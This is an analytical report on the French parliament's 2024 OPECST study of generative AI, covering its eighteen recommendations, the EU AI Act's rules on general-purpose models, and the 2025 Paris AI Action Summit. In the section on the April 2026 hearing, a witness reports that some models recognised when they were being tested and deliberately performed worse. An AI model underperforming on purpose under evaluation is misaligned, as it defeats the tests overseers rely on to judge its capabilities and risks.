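# The French parliament's 2024 report on generative AI: its recommendations and their reception

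## The report and its eighteen recommendations

In November 2024 three members of the French parliament completed a study of about 380 pages on generative artificial intelligence, the kind of AI that produces text, images or other content on request. *ChatGPT, et après ?* ("ChatGPT, and then what?") (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) explains how the technology works, assesses its political, economic and cultural effects, and ends with 18 recommendations. Five concern the AI Action Summit that France was about to host in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and the other thirteen concern French domestic policy.

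The three wrote it for the Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST, or "the Office"), which the National Assembly and the Senate share. Eighteen deputies and eighteen senators sit on the Office, which by law informs parliamentary debate on science and technology. It cannot legislate or instruct ministers, and its reports are not binding, so their weight depends on the quality of the evidence and on how many political camps support them. In the minutes of the meeting on this report, OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024), the Office's chair, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, asks members to leave party positions to the committees and the two chambers, and to seek the widest possible scientific consensus.

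### Origins and authors

The bureaus of both chambers, the groups of senior members who run each house, requested the report in July 2023. Piednoir called this joint procedure rare. The presidents of the two chambers, Yaël Braun-Pivet and Gérard Larcher, had initiated it to mark the Office's fortieth anniversary. A single committee chair can also request a study. According to OPECST's *Examen de la note scientifique sur les impacts environnementaux et sanitaires* (2026), the chair of the Assembly's economic affairs committee requested one on the pesticide acetamiprid in September 2025.

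The bureaus wanted to know what had changed since the Office's first report on AI, which Claude de Ganay, a deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a senator, published in March 2017. Its 15 proposals included stronger public research, European industrial champions and computing lessons from primary school on. A few months later, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT. In 2018 Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy who then chaired the Office, wrote a separate report for the government, and President Emmanuel Macron based a national AI strategy on it. Sabatou and colleagues consider the unfulfilled proposals of 2017 still valid, which helps explain why several reappear in 2024 with little change.

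In October 2023 the Office named four rapporteurs, the members who carry out an inquiry and sign its report. They were Alexandre Sabatou, a deputy of Marine Le Pen's party, the Rassemblement national; Patrick Chaize, a senator of the conservative Les Républicains; Corinne Narassiguin, a Socialist senator; and Huguette Tiegna, a deputy of President Macron's party, Renaissance. Tiegna lost her seat in July 2024, after Macron had dissolved the Assembly. Because only sitting members may present or sign a report, this one, which sharply criticises Macron's AI policy, had no signatory from his party.

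The rapporteurs heard regulators, ministry officials, researchers and companies, including Mistral AI, the best-known French developer of language models. In February 2024 they travelled to Britain, where they met the AI Safety Institute and Google DeepMind. In April they spent a week in New York, Washington and San Francisco, with meetings in Congress and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and then made short visits to Brussels and the Netherlands. Some of these meetings visibly influenced the recommendations. The rapporteurs took a Dutch coalition of public and private AI organisations as their model for mobilising the French sector, and they want the public to hear the "rather optimistic" view of AI that they associate with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

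They also compared France's strategy with 17 others, six in the European Union (Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Estonia and Finland) and eleven elsewhere, including the United States, China, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. For the European cases, they sent questionnaires to embassy science services. The comparison mostly provides examples to copy. Finland is the model for public education in AI and Spain for language data, while India and China show how a state can try to bring its emigrant researchers home.

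The report has three parts. The first recounts the history of AI, explains its techniques, and ends with the value chain, which runs from raw materials and chips through data centres and models to applications. The second covers the issues AI raises, including sovereignty, disinformation, existential risk, jobs, copyright and scientific research. The third covers national strategies, the EU's rules and about ten competing projects for world governance, and closes with the recommendations.

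### The diagnosis

Sabatou and colleagues describe AI as first of all American, and it is also mostly private. Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta dominate the field, Nvidia supplies all of them with processors, and company laboratories are well ahead of public research. Citing an October 2024 McKinsey study, Sabatou and colleagues put Europe's market share below 5% in raw materials, chip design, chip manufacturing, cloud infrastructure and supercomputers. Europe leads in one narrow segment, the machines that etch chips, thanks to the Dutch company ASML. The rapporteurs fear that France and Europe will become a "digital colony", a phrase Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly used in 2013. Their concern is cultural as well as economic, because they argue that models favouring English and American references would make people think alike.

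The rapporteurs judge the French response harshly. President François Hollande's government launched a plan called France IA in January 2017, but it was dropped after the election that spring. Macron's strategy of March 2018 had €1.5 billion in funding and aimed to make France a world leader. The rapporteurs say it led mainly to four interdisciplinary AI institutes, some professorial chairs and doctorates, and public supercomputers. They worry that these machines are too small. Jean Zay, one of the main public supercomputers for French AI research, was to have 1,456 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2024, while Elon Musk's company xAI already had 100,000 in a single installation and planned to double that.

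The rapporteurs complain about money, but their main criticism is that nobody was in charge of the strategy, which they say changes with the president's announcements. France has had a national AI coordinator since 2018, first in the state's IT directorate and later in a small team at the economy ministry, but the coordinator has had no real authority over how the strategy was carried out. The first coordinator left in November 2019, and the government did not replace him until March 2020. The second left in the summer of 2022, and the post stood empty for about six months.

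The rapporteurs rely here on the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, which examined the strategy in April 2023. It ranked France 10th of 47 countries by number of AI publications in 2021, but 44th relative to GDP. The rapporteurs are inconsistent about what the audit shows. In their summary, they write that France continued to fall behind after 2018, but in their chapter on the subject, they conclude that the strategy mostly kept the country from slipping further. We can't tell which is right from the rankings they quote, which cover a single year. The evidence on leadership is stronger because the vacancies are documented.

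Finally, the rapporteurs consider the EU's reliance on regulation insufficient against the size and lead of the United States and China. They also find the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, complex and unhelpful to innovation. Rules can constrain foreign suppliers without creating domestic ones, so the report recommends building an independent industry along the whole value chain, even one that does not try to match the Americans or the Chinese. The slogan for this is that a good AI at home is better than a very good one abroad, and Sabatou told the Office he thought it was the most important recommendation.

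### The recommendations

The rapporteurs kept the list short to make it easier to communicate, and asked the president and the government to turn it quickly into working measures. The "transversal approach" in the first item means addressing AI's economic, social, cultural and educational aspects together, rather than only its safety risks.

**Five recommendations for the Paris summit**

| No. | Recommendation | Actor, sum or deadline, if any |
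|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gain recognition for the principle of a transversal approach to AI and give up the approach turned exclusively towards risks | Actor: the summit's participants, in a final declaration |
| 2 | Propose placing the world governance of AI under a single international organisation | Actor: the United Nations, through a new specialised agency |
| 3 | Initiate the framework of a global and multidimensional regulation of AI, drawing on the work of the OECD and the EU | Aim only |
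| 4 | Announce a European programme of cooperation in AI, with at least France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain | Actor: the five states |
| 5 | Involve Parliament in organising the summit | Actor: one deputy and one senator, on the steering committee |

All five had the summit as their deadline, less than eleven weeks after the Office adopted them. For the UN agency, the regulatory framework and the European programme, however, only the announcement was due by then. The rapporteurs set no budget for these three and no date for establishing them.

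**Thirteen recommendations for national policy**

| No. | Recommendation | Actor, sum or deadline, if any |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Develop an autonomous French or European industry across the whole AI value chain | Aim only |
| 7 | Set up a public policy for AI with objectives, resources and tools for monitoring and evaluation | Aim only |
| 8 | Organise the strategic steering of public AI policy at the highest level | Actor: the national coordinator, attached to the prime minister |
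| 9 | Train pupils and students from school to university, the workforce and the general public in AI | Aim only |
| 10 | Support the deployment of these technologies at work and in society, notably through continuing training | Aim only |
| 11 | Launch a broad social dialogue on AI and what is at stake in it | Aim only |
| 12 | Mobilise and coordinate the French AI ecosystem | Partners named (universities, research centres such as Inria, companies), but nobody in charge |
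| 13 | Renew the Confiance.ai programme or set up an equivalent project | Actor: the government, in particular the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. Sum: about €3.75 million a year, the state's past contribution |
| 14 | Support public AI research according to criteria of transversality and diversity of technologies | Aim only |
| 15 | Take up the challenge of standardisation in AI | Actors: Afnor, the standards body, and Cofrac, the accreditation body |
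| 16 | Ensure sovereign control of data from French and French-speaking cultures and create datasets around French-speaking cultures | Archives named (the national library and the national audiovisual institute), but nobody in charge |
| 17 | Prepare a reform of intellectual property rights, including copyright, to adapt them to the uses of generative AI | Aim only |
| 18 | Entrust OPECST with monitoring and regularly evaluating the government's AI policy | Actor: OPECST |

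Many of the recommendations respond directly to problems the rapporteurs identified. They found that no one was in charge of the strategy, so they recommend that the coordinator report to the prime minister and that the Office check the results. They welcomed the appointment of a junior minister for AI and digital affairs but called it a symbolic first step. They would also abandon the "Start-up Nation", Macron's slogan for an economy led by young technology firms, together with its public support arm, French Tech, which they call elitist and ill-suited. They want to replace it with a policy of digital sovereignty, meaning the ability to build and control the technology a country depends on.

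The research recommendation has a similar origin. The rapporteurs complain that Villani's 2018 report looked only at deep learning, the technique then in fashion, and they do not want public laboratories to repeat the mistake with transformers. They ask for work on combining today's statistical systems with symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit logical rules, and on models that represent the physical world. They also object to European countries sending experts from American or Chinese companies to the committees that draft technical standards for AI. To counter American cultural dominance, they want French-language datasets, which could include regional languages such as Breton, Occitan and Corsican.

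The rapporteurs suggest ways to pursue several of the broader aims. For the social dialogue, they propose three-way talks and perhaps a "Grenelle" of AI, French shorthand for a large national negotiation. For copyright, they want a debate on neighbouring rights, which already entitle performers and press publishers to payment for certain uses of their work. They do not specify who would convene these discussions or when.

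The thirteen national recommendations contain one sum and no deadline, and seven of them state only an aim. Yet recommendation 7 criticizes the government for announcing a strategy without objectives, resources or means of follow-up. The government's own AI Commission, chaired by Anne Bouverot and Philippe Aghion, had shown in March 2024 that costing was possible by pricing 21 of its 25 recommendations, for a total of €27 billion over five years. Of that, €7.7 billion was for a European supply of chips suited to AI. Recommendation 6 gives no figure, although chips are only one part of the chain it covers. The rapporteurs thought it unlikely that the state would find €27 billion. There is a fair case for leaving the figures to ministers, since an assessment office cannot commit public money.

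The wording "French or European" in the same recommendation also accommodates both sides of a disagreement. At the adoption meeting, Narassiguin argued for sovereignty on a European scale, while Sabatou wanted France to do as much as possible by itself.

The only recommendation that includes a sum of money concerns Confiance.ai, a programme in which industrial companies and laboratories built tools for using trustworthy AI in critical sectors such as energy, defence and transport. It ended in 2024 after costing €45 million over four years, a third of it from the state. To show how low this cost was, the rapporteurs call it 1% of the AI Commission's proposed spending, which they misstate here as €37 billion. The 1% figure understates their case, because the state's share, €3.75 million a year, was less than 0.1% of the roughly €5.4 billion a year that the Commission had proposed.

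### The vote

The Office examined the report on the morning of 28 November 2024. After about two hours, it unanimously adopted the text and authorised its publication. The OPECST minutes list ten of the 36 members as present, three deputies and seven senators, including the three rapporteurs. Twelve others had sent apologies. Senator Daniel Salmon voted in favour despite misgivings about how the first recommendation treats risk. The vote shows that a nationalist deputy, a conservative senator and a Socialist senator could agree on the same recommendations. It is weak evidence of what the other 26 members thought, and it did not bind either chamber.

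## The report, the EU AI Act and France's negotiating position

Most of the criticism of the AI Act that the rapporteurs heard was about its rules on AI models, which the French government had tried to keep out of the law in autumn 2023. The rapporteurs have much less criticism of the rules on how people use AI.

### Rules on uses and rules on models

In April 2018 the European Commission relied on existing rules for personal data, product safety and liability, and did not plan an AI law. By February 2020 it wanted specific rules for high-risk systems, and on 21 April 2021 it proposed the regulation that became the AI Act.

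The proposal regulated AI by use, with stricter rules for riskier uses. It banned a few outright, such as social scoring. It allowed others under strict conditions, including AI that helps select job applicants, run critical infrastructure or decide asylum cases. Companies offering a chatbot only had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. Most AI, such as spam filters, faced few or no obligations.

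The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then added rules for general-purpose AI models. These models have no single use to grade, because they can do a wide range of tasks and other companies can build them into their own products. Sabatou and colleagues see the added rules as a change of philosophy, from regulating uses to regulating the technology itself.

Every provider of such a model has some basic duties, set out in Article 53. The rapporteurs mistakenly place them in Article 50, which is about telling people that they are dealing with AI, as the rapporteurs themselves write one page earlier. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training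 content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The wrong reference matters because the rapporteurs never list these duties, so readers cannot judge from the report how heavy they are.

The Act applies the label "systemic risk" to the most capable models. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides it is equivalent to one that does. The Commission weighs seven criteria, including the model's size, training data and number of users. Providers of these models must also run tests that include simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks the models pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from intruders.

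A company that trains a large model and sells a recruitment tool based on it has to follow both sets of rules. The rapporteurs also object to the number of bodies involved: an AI Office inside the Commission, a board of member states, an advisory forum and a scientific panel. They think the Commission could have done the work with its existing digital department. The timetable runs from 2024 to 2031, and they write that calling it an *usine à gaz*, a hopelessly convoluted contraption, would be a euphemism. All this supports the charge that the Act is complex, but it is not evidence that the Act has held back innovation. Nobody could have measured that effect in November 2024, because none of the Act's main obligations applied yet.

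### The computing threshold

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations. The rapporteurs write "operations per second", but that measures a computer's speed, and the threshold is for the total number of operations in training.

To show how the count works, they use a common approximation:

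operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments the developer trains it on. The 6 is roughly how many operations the computer does per parameter for each token. It does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

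The rapporteurs apply this to Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They give it 15 billion training tokens and place it "just below" the threshold. With those figures, the result is 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^9) = 7.2 × 10^20, more than ten thousand times too small. But Meta's announcement of Llama 3 in April 2024 gave over 15 trillion tokens. The slip probably came from translation, since an English trillion is a French *billion*. The corrected sum is:

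6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

That is about a fourteenth of the threshold. Meta would have needed some 208 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 with a model of this size. Its largest model of 2024, with 405 billion parameters and a similar amount of text, exceeds the threshold at about 3.6 × 10^25. The error matters for the argument about innovation because a reader of the report would think that the Act very nearly puts a model that runs on a single graphics card in its strictest category, when such models are far below the threshold.

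The rapporteurs note that President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, with lighter reporting duties. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, also criticised the threshold, but not for burdening young companies. He told the rapporteurs that future models would achieve far more with much less computing. If he is right, the Act may miss powerful models. The Act has partial remedies. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk category, and the threshold itself can be revised, according to a European Commission Q&A (2025). A provider above the threshold can also contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes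 guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

### What France wanted in autumn 2023

The rapporteurs write briefly that France and Germany blocked the negotiations for fear that rules on models would slow innovation at companies such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Italy took the same side. On 10 November 2023 the European Parliament's staff walked out of a technical meeting because the three governments would not accept binding rules on foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models.

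About a week later the three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper, which Reuters and Euractiv reported on. They argued that the risk lies in the applications of AI, not in the technology, and that Europe should not impose untested rules on developers. Under what they called "mandatory self-regulation", developers would commit to codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing each model's capabilities and limits and how they had tested it. There would be no penalties at first, but a system of sanctions could follow if companies repeatedly broke their commitments.

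Mistral was central to the French case, though it was only half a year old. One of its founders later told a National Assembly inquiry that they had started it on 28 April 2023, with about fifteen people, because they saw an oligopoly forming among American companies. Mistral argued publicly that the Act should regulate products, not models. Cédric O, who had been Macron's digital minister until 2022, advised the company, held shares in it and campaigned against the rules on models. His role made it easy for opponents to say that France was defending one company's interests.

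Opponents, including members of the European Parliament, also argued that exempting model developers from obligations would leave the whole burden of compliance on the companies that build on their models, which lack the means to meet it. A small company that builds a medical or legal tool on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or repair the model's faults. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology businesses, agreed. This argument weakens the claim that lighter rules on models would help European start-ups, because far more of them use models than train them.

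The rapporteurs provide some evidence against relying on companies' promises. Apple and Meta declined to join the AI Pact, the voluntary commitments that the Commission proposed in September 2024. In their survey of industry initiatives, the rapporteurs regret that self-regulation seldom leads to precise standards, let alone binding rules. They share the French government's dislike of rules on models, but they do not defend the alternative it proposed.

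In the compromise reached on 9 December 2023, the governments accepted binding duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France got some of what it wanted. The computing threshold limited the heavier duties to a few models, and open-source developers got their exemption. Codes of practice, which France had wanted in place of legal obligations, became a way to meet them. Under Article 53, providers may use an approved code to show that they comply until a European standard exists, and providers that don't follow one must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Macron attacked the deal within days, and France withheld its agreement until the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously in February 2024.

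The French parliament had not pressed the same case. On 15 November 2023, between the walkout and the joint paper, the National Assembly's European affairs committee debated its own position. Its rapporteur, Constance Le Grip, a deputy from Macron's party, said in her presentation that rules on foundation models should rest on proven risks, and that excessive constraints so early in the value chain could stop an AI industry from emerging (Le Grip, 2023, *L'harmonisation des règles concernant l'intelligence artificielle*). Yet when she listed the disputes still open in Brussels, she named the AI Office and police uses of AI, but not foundation models.

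The opinion the committee adopted does not mention foundation models. In it, the committee welcomes a risk-based framework, asks for requirements suited to a company's size, and hopes for a deal by the end of the year. It also asks for a review clause, because the technology could soon make the law obsolete. The committee removed a reference to a "flexible framework" for European companies after Manuel Bompard, of the left-wing La France insoumise, objected that it implied weaker protection of rights. The opinion therefore offers little support for delaying the Act over foundation models.

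Sabatou spoke in the same debate, a year before he presented the Office's report. He called the AI Act progress and said that his party's group had voted for it in the European Parliament in June 2023. The version it voted for already contained duties for foundation models. But he complained that Europe was "obsessed" with regulation when it should be investing. He warned that if Europe fell too far behind, it would depend on foreign AI that was better than its own and did not respect its rules.

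### Whether Europe regulated too early

Gilles Babinet and Joëlle Tolédano, who co-chaired the Conseil national du numérique, the government's advisory council on digital affairs, gave the rapporteurs the economic case against early rules. Babinet objected that the Act imposes obligations before anyone can predict well how AI will affect markets, which he said tends to favour large American companies over new European ones. Tolédano, an economist, compared the cost of complying with the systemic-risk rules to the revenue of a company like Mistral, which takes in much less than its American rivals.

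Her argument is plausible for a company that trains very large models on a modest income, because some compliance costs do not shrink with revenue, but it applies to few others. A start-up that trains small models has no systemic-risk duties, and one that only uses other companies' models benefits from the information their providers must supply. The rapporteurs do not estimate the costs, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown. They also heard from three researchers in computing and robotics, Laurence Devillers, Serge Abiteboul and Raja Chatila, who saw value in binding AI companies to standards, including standards for models.

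The disagreement also arose at the rapporteurs' own meeting, according to the OPECST minutes. Senator Anne-Catherine Loisier warned against regulating too soon. She said that Americans find a market first and write the rules afterwards, while Europeans do the opposite. She argued that France should build up its own industry before imposing too many standards, and cited the head of the software company Dassault Systèmes, who had told a Senate committee the same thing.

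Sabatou agreed with her and said the rapporteurs preferred governance through the United Nations for this reason, since the EU was not necessarily the right level. He mentioned French engineers in San Francisco who had left for a less restrictive environment. His colleagues took other explanations from the meetings there. Narassiguin stressed research budgets and the chance to work with the best people in the field, and Chaize mentioned pay and the freedom to pursue exciting projects. The Act's obligations had not yet begun to apply, so it is unlikely to have caused much of this emigration.

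A UN framework would put European and American companies under the same rules, which would address the worry about competition. But Narassiguin told the meeting that no binding international framework would emerge in the short term, partly because China and the United States have conflicting interests. Until one emerged, Sabatou's preference would leave models without binding rules in Europe.

Narassiguin gave European regulation more credit. She argued that companies adapt to EU rules to enter the European market and so raise standards elsewhere, as they did after the EU's data protection regulation of 2016. She added that American companies complain about such rules in public but are rather glad to have them, because they can cite them to reassure customers. The data protection precedent shows that Europe can change how foreign companies behave, but not that European competitors benefit.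 She too wanted heavy investment in European companies and rules flexible enough not to slow innovation.

Sabatou also said that the law should regulate the uses and purposes of a technology, not the technology itself. He gave the example of deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings, and asked whether people who spread them should face penalties. His position is close to the Commission's 2021 approach and the 2023 joint paper. It fits badly with recommendation 3, which takes the work of the EU and the OECD as the starting point for global regulation. In that recommendation, the rapporteurs say regulators should pay specific attention to the design, training and adjustment of models as well as their use. Such a framework would regulate models, as does the part of the AI Act that the rapporteurs like least.

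### Who writes the technical standards

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. Whoever writes the standards therefore decides much of what the law requires in practice. The rapporteurs expected ten such standards for AI.

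Two private European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, prepare the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which can also adopt international ones. National standards bodies send the experts. The representative of France's body, Afnor, is Patrick Bezombes, the committee's vice-chair. He told the rapporteurs that people from large non-European technology groups are often behind the delegations of other member states and push for lighter and poorer standards. He gave them a list of committee members with ties to such companies. He also regretted that Cofrac, the French accreditation body, took little part in the discussions.

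In Recommendation 15, the rapporteurs follow his testimony closely. They ask France to involve Afnor and above all Cofrac more, to maintain or increase funding for standards bodies, and to urge its European partners to choose their representatives more carefully. Their case depends heavily on one witness, who works for a body that would receive some of the money, and they do not name the people on his list. But the incentive he describes is real, because committee work takes years and large companies can afford to pay for it.

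Bezombes also disputed the idea that standards penalise small companies. Manufacturers such as Airbus and Alstom accept strict standards because a single serious failure would ruin their reputation, whereas digital companies are used to releasing flawed products and fixing them later. He argued that when an AI product fails badly, customers lose confidence in the whole market, including small suppliers, as happened with self-driving cars. He therefore believed that good standards protect the young companies that Babinet and Tolédano worry about.

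### The Act in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* (2025). Models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025, about two months late. Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, and the resulting Digital Omnibus on AI has been in force since 27 July 2026. It mainly postpones the rules for high-risk uses, by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and policing, and by a year to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating this as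 a general pause.

The reasons for the delay support the rapporteurs' 2024 complaint that governments and the Commission were neglecting standards. The legislators concede in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that standards were late, that member states were slow to set up their authorities, and that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. More time solves the problem of lateness but does not address the rapporteurs' main concern, which was the influence of foreign companies on the standards committees.

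The amendment also partly addresses the complaint about complexity and cost. It extends the concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones, softens the duty to train staff in AI, and lets the Commission limit requirements that duplicate equally strict rules for particular products. But it adds new dates to a timetable that the rapporteurs already found absurd. It also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, which partly meets Sabatou's wish for action on deepfakes.

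The rules on models, which France had tried to stop, have applied for more than a year, and Tolédano's objection to their cost still stands. The Commission's current version of Article 53 shows no amendment to the basic duties, and according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the new regulation rolled back nothing already in force. It gave more time to companies facing the rules on high-risk uses, the kind of regulation that Sabatou and the French government had said they preferred.

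## The five recommendations for the Paris summit

Sabatou hoped that a global framework would spare European companies from having to follow rules that their rivals did not, and the Paris summit was France's best chance to argue for one. It was the third in a series. Britain had hosted the first, the "AI Safety Summit", at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and France called its own the "AI Action Summit".

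### Giving up an approach "exclusively" about risk

At Bletchley, governments focused on the most advanced models. Ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google and Mistral supported government safety tests of models before release, and the participants commissioned Bengio's scientific report. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to adopt safety frameworks. A new network of national AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024, a week before the Office adopted its report.

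Sabatou and colleagues accept that safety raises real questions, but they want governments to go further. In recommendation 1, they ask for recognition of the transversal approach and argue that existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) should not take up too much of this summit or later ones, because AI already poses risks that are certain.

The word "exclusively" overstates how narrow the earlier summits were. The rapporteurs themselves report that one of Bletchley's five aims was to highlight the benefits of AI, and that its round tables covered health care, disinformation and access for all regions of the world. They also write that the Bletchley signatories recognised existential risks, but the signatories' phrase was "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which can include harm short of extinction.

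The rapporteurs also thought the five themes France had chosen for Paris left out two priorities, education and digital sovereignty. They proposed changing the theme of culture to "education and culture", and the theme of AI in the public interest to "digital sovereignty and general interest".

Senator Salmon voted for the report but expressed misgivings about the first recommendation just before the vote. According to the OPECST minutes, he said its wording could suggest that the Office wanted to sweep the risks under the carpet. Piednoir replied that the rapporteurs wanted to show what AI contributes to daily life without neglecting the risks, which were real, and that he found the report balanced.

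Piednoir was right about the report as a whole, which has long passages on cyberattacks, disinformation and jobs. But Salmon was talking about one sentence, which ministers and diplomats would read without the other 380 pages. The reasoning behind that sentence also goes further than Piednoir's answer. Besides adding other subjects to the agenda, the rapporteurs want less time spent on one particular risk, because they think it improbable.

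### The premise about general AI

The rapporteurs define general AI as a system that can do any cognitive task a human can. They use "singularity" for the point at which such a system overtakes humans in everything. They consider general AI possible but not at all certain, the singularity less likely, and an existential risk from it less likely still.

That ranking is correct, but it proves little. If disaster requires all three steps, its probability is a product:

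P(disaster) = P(general AI) × P(singularity, given general AI) × P(disaster, given singularity)

The product can never exceed its first factor, but it can still be too large to ignore. With invented values of 50%, 40% and 10%, the product is 2%, and few people would dismiss a 2% chance of the end of humanity. The rapporteurs do not estimate any of the three factors.

The rapporteurs are inconsistent about how likely general AI is. At the adoption meeting, Narassiguin called it "uncertain and distant", while the published summary calls it only "uncertain". In the full report, the rapporteurs write that no rational analysis supports predicting it in the short or medium term, but also that it is possible in the medium term. A page later, they write that scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers add computing power and data, make it fairly probable. They stress that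 this is a conjecture and that progress could level off. They cite press reports from November 2024 that OpenAI's next model was improving less than its predecessors had, and Sam Altman's denial that his company had hit a wall.

Yann LeCun, whom they met at New York University, gave them the main technical argument for calm. He said current AI lacks common sense, an understanding of time and the physical world, and the ability to plan complex tasks or act on goals of its own. He saw no obstacle to general AI in the long run but thought the transformer did little to bring it closer.

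Bengio called himself "agnostic" about general AI. The rapporteurs count him among the "moderate pessimists", who argue that nobody in 2017 foresaw what ChatGPT could do in 2024, and that the consequences of general AI would be so great that governments should prepare without waiting for certainty. The rapporteurs find this position better founded than outright alarm, but object that it still assumes an existential risk. But it assumes only that the risk might be real. Bengio and LeCun disagreed about timing, but LeCun's doubts about transformers don't settle the practical question of how much precaution an uncertain danger justifies.

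The rapporteurs also suspect that some warnings serve transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. Their chief example is Elon Musk. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, while investing in AI himself and promoting brain implants as a way for humans to keep up. When Piednoir asked about a moratorium, Narassiguin called the idea illusory and accused Musk of trying to slow down his competitors. Musk's interests are a good reason to distrust his advice, but they don't affect whether the danger exists, and Bengio, who was not selling implants, signed the same letter.

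### The premise in April 2026

The Office returned to the subject at a public hearing on 2 April 2026 (OPECST, *Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA ? »*, 2026). Piednoir said that the Office had predicted some of the current developments in its 2024 report, but that others were arriving faster than it had imagined. Sabatou said that most tests showed exponential progress. He recalled LeCun's prediction that developers would dig until they struck a layer of granite, and Bengio's view that general AI could come very quickly. This is a stronger view than the "agnostic" one that Sabatou and his colleagues had attributed to Bengio in 2024.

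Two witnesses described how much AI had improved in a year. Patrick Pérez, who runs the Paris laboratory Kyutai, said that language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields. He credited techniques that let a model break a hard question into simpler parts before answering. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, of the national computing institute Inria, said that AI had moved from the level of a mathematics student to that of a researcher. He said some of his colleagues could now obtain proofs in hours that would have taken them weeks.

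Others were more cautious. Laurent Simon, a computer scientist at Bordeaux, said that the models do not reason in the strict sense, since they can reach correct conclusions through false steps. The philosopher Daniel Andler warned that some obstacles are never overcome. LeCun had left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build models that represent the physical world.

This evidence weakens the case for calling general AI distant, which rested partly on the expectation that progress was about to slow, but it doesn't show that general AI is near. LeCun may still be right that language models need something more to become generally intelligent, but the prediction Sabatou attributed to him, that advances would become much smaller, looked wrong by April 2026.

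Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, raised a different objection. He told the Office that general-purpose models had reached an advanced level in virology, and that biosecurity experts thought the probability of a man-made pandemic had already risen fivefold. He also said that, at least in experiments, some models recognised when they were being tested and deliberately did worse. CeSIA campaigns for stricter rules, and the fivefold figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. But the 2024 argument does not account well for his pandemic example. The rapporteurs contrasted remote existential risks with direct, present ones, and an engineered pandemic fits neither category well because it would be catastrophic but would require neither general AI nor a singularity.

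Summing up part of that discussion, Narassiguin said that existential risks remained very present and had been set aside somewhat in favour of shorter-term ones. She had helped to recommend that choice in recommendation 1, which she did not withdraw. Piednoir was less moved by the discussion. He thought that nobody could stop AI and that trying to go much beyond safeguards such as protecting personal data and copyright would be illusory.

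### What the summit adopted

The summit was broad, as the rapporteurs had wished, but they had little influence on its scope. In November 2024 they reported that the government had already organised it by theme, and called this good news. A citizens' consultation for the summit had closed by then, and its report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), came out on 21 November with an introduction about jobs, health and culture. The working group on governance had started even earlier. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, write that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups met for seven months and took a broad view of the subject.

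The tone was also similar. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promises to "demystify" AI and move it "from science fiction to reality", and the Office had been calling for demystification since 2017. The most likely explanation is that the government and the rapporteurs shared an outlook common in French debate.

The proposed changes to the themes are a better test of the report's influence, because the rapporteurs asked for something the government had not planned. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Neither education nor sovereignty appears in the titles. Education did enter the programme at a lower level, as better access to educational services was among the aims of the 35 "Convergence IA" projects the French government selected for the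 summit.

The final declaration, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is transversal in substance, although the signatories did not formally adopt a "transversal approach" or renounce a risk-based one. They set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation. They also agreed on a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work and an observatory at the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use.

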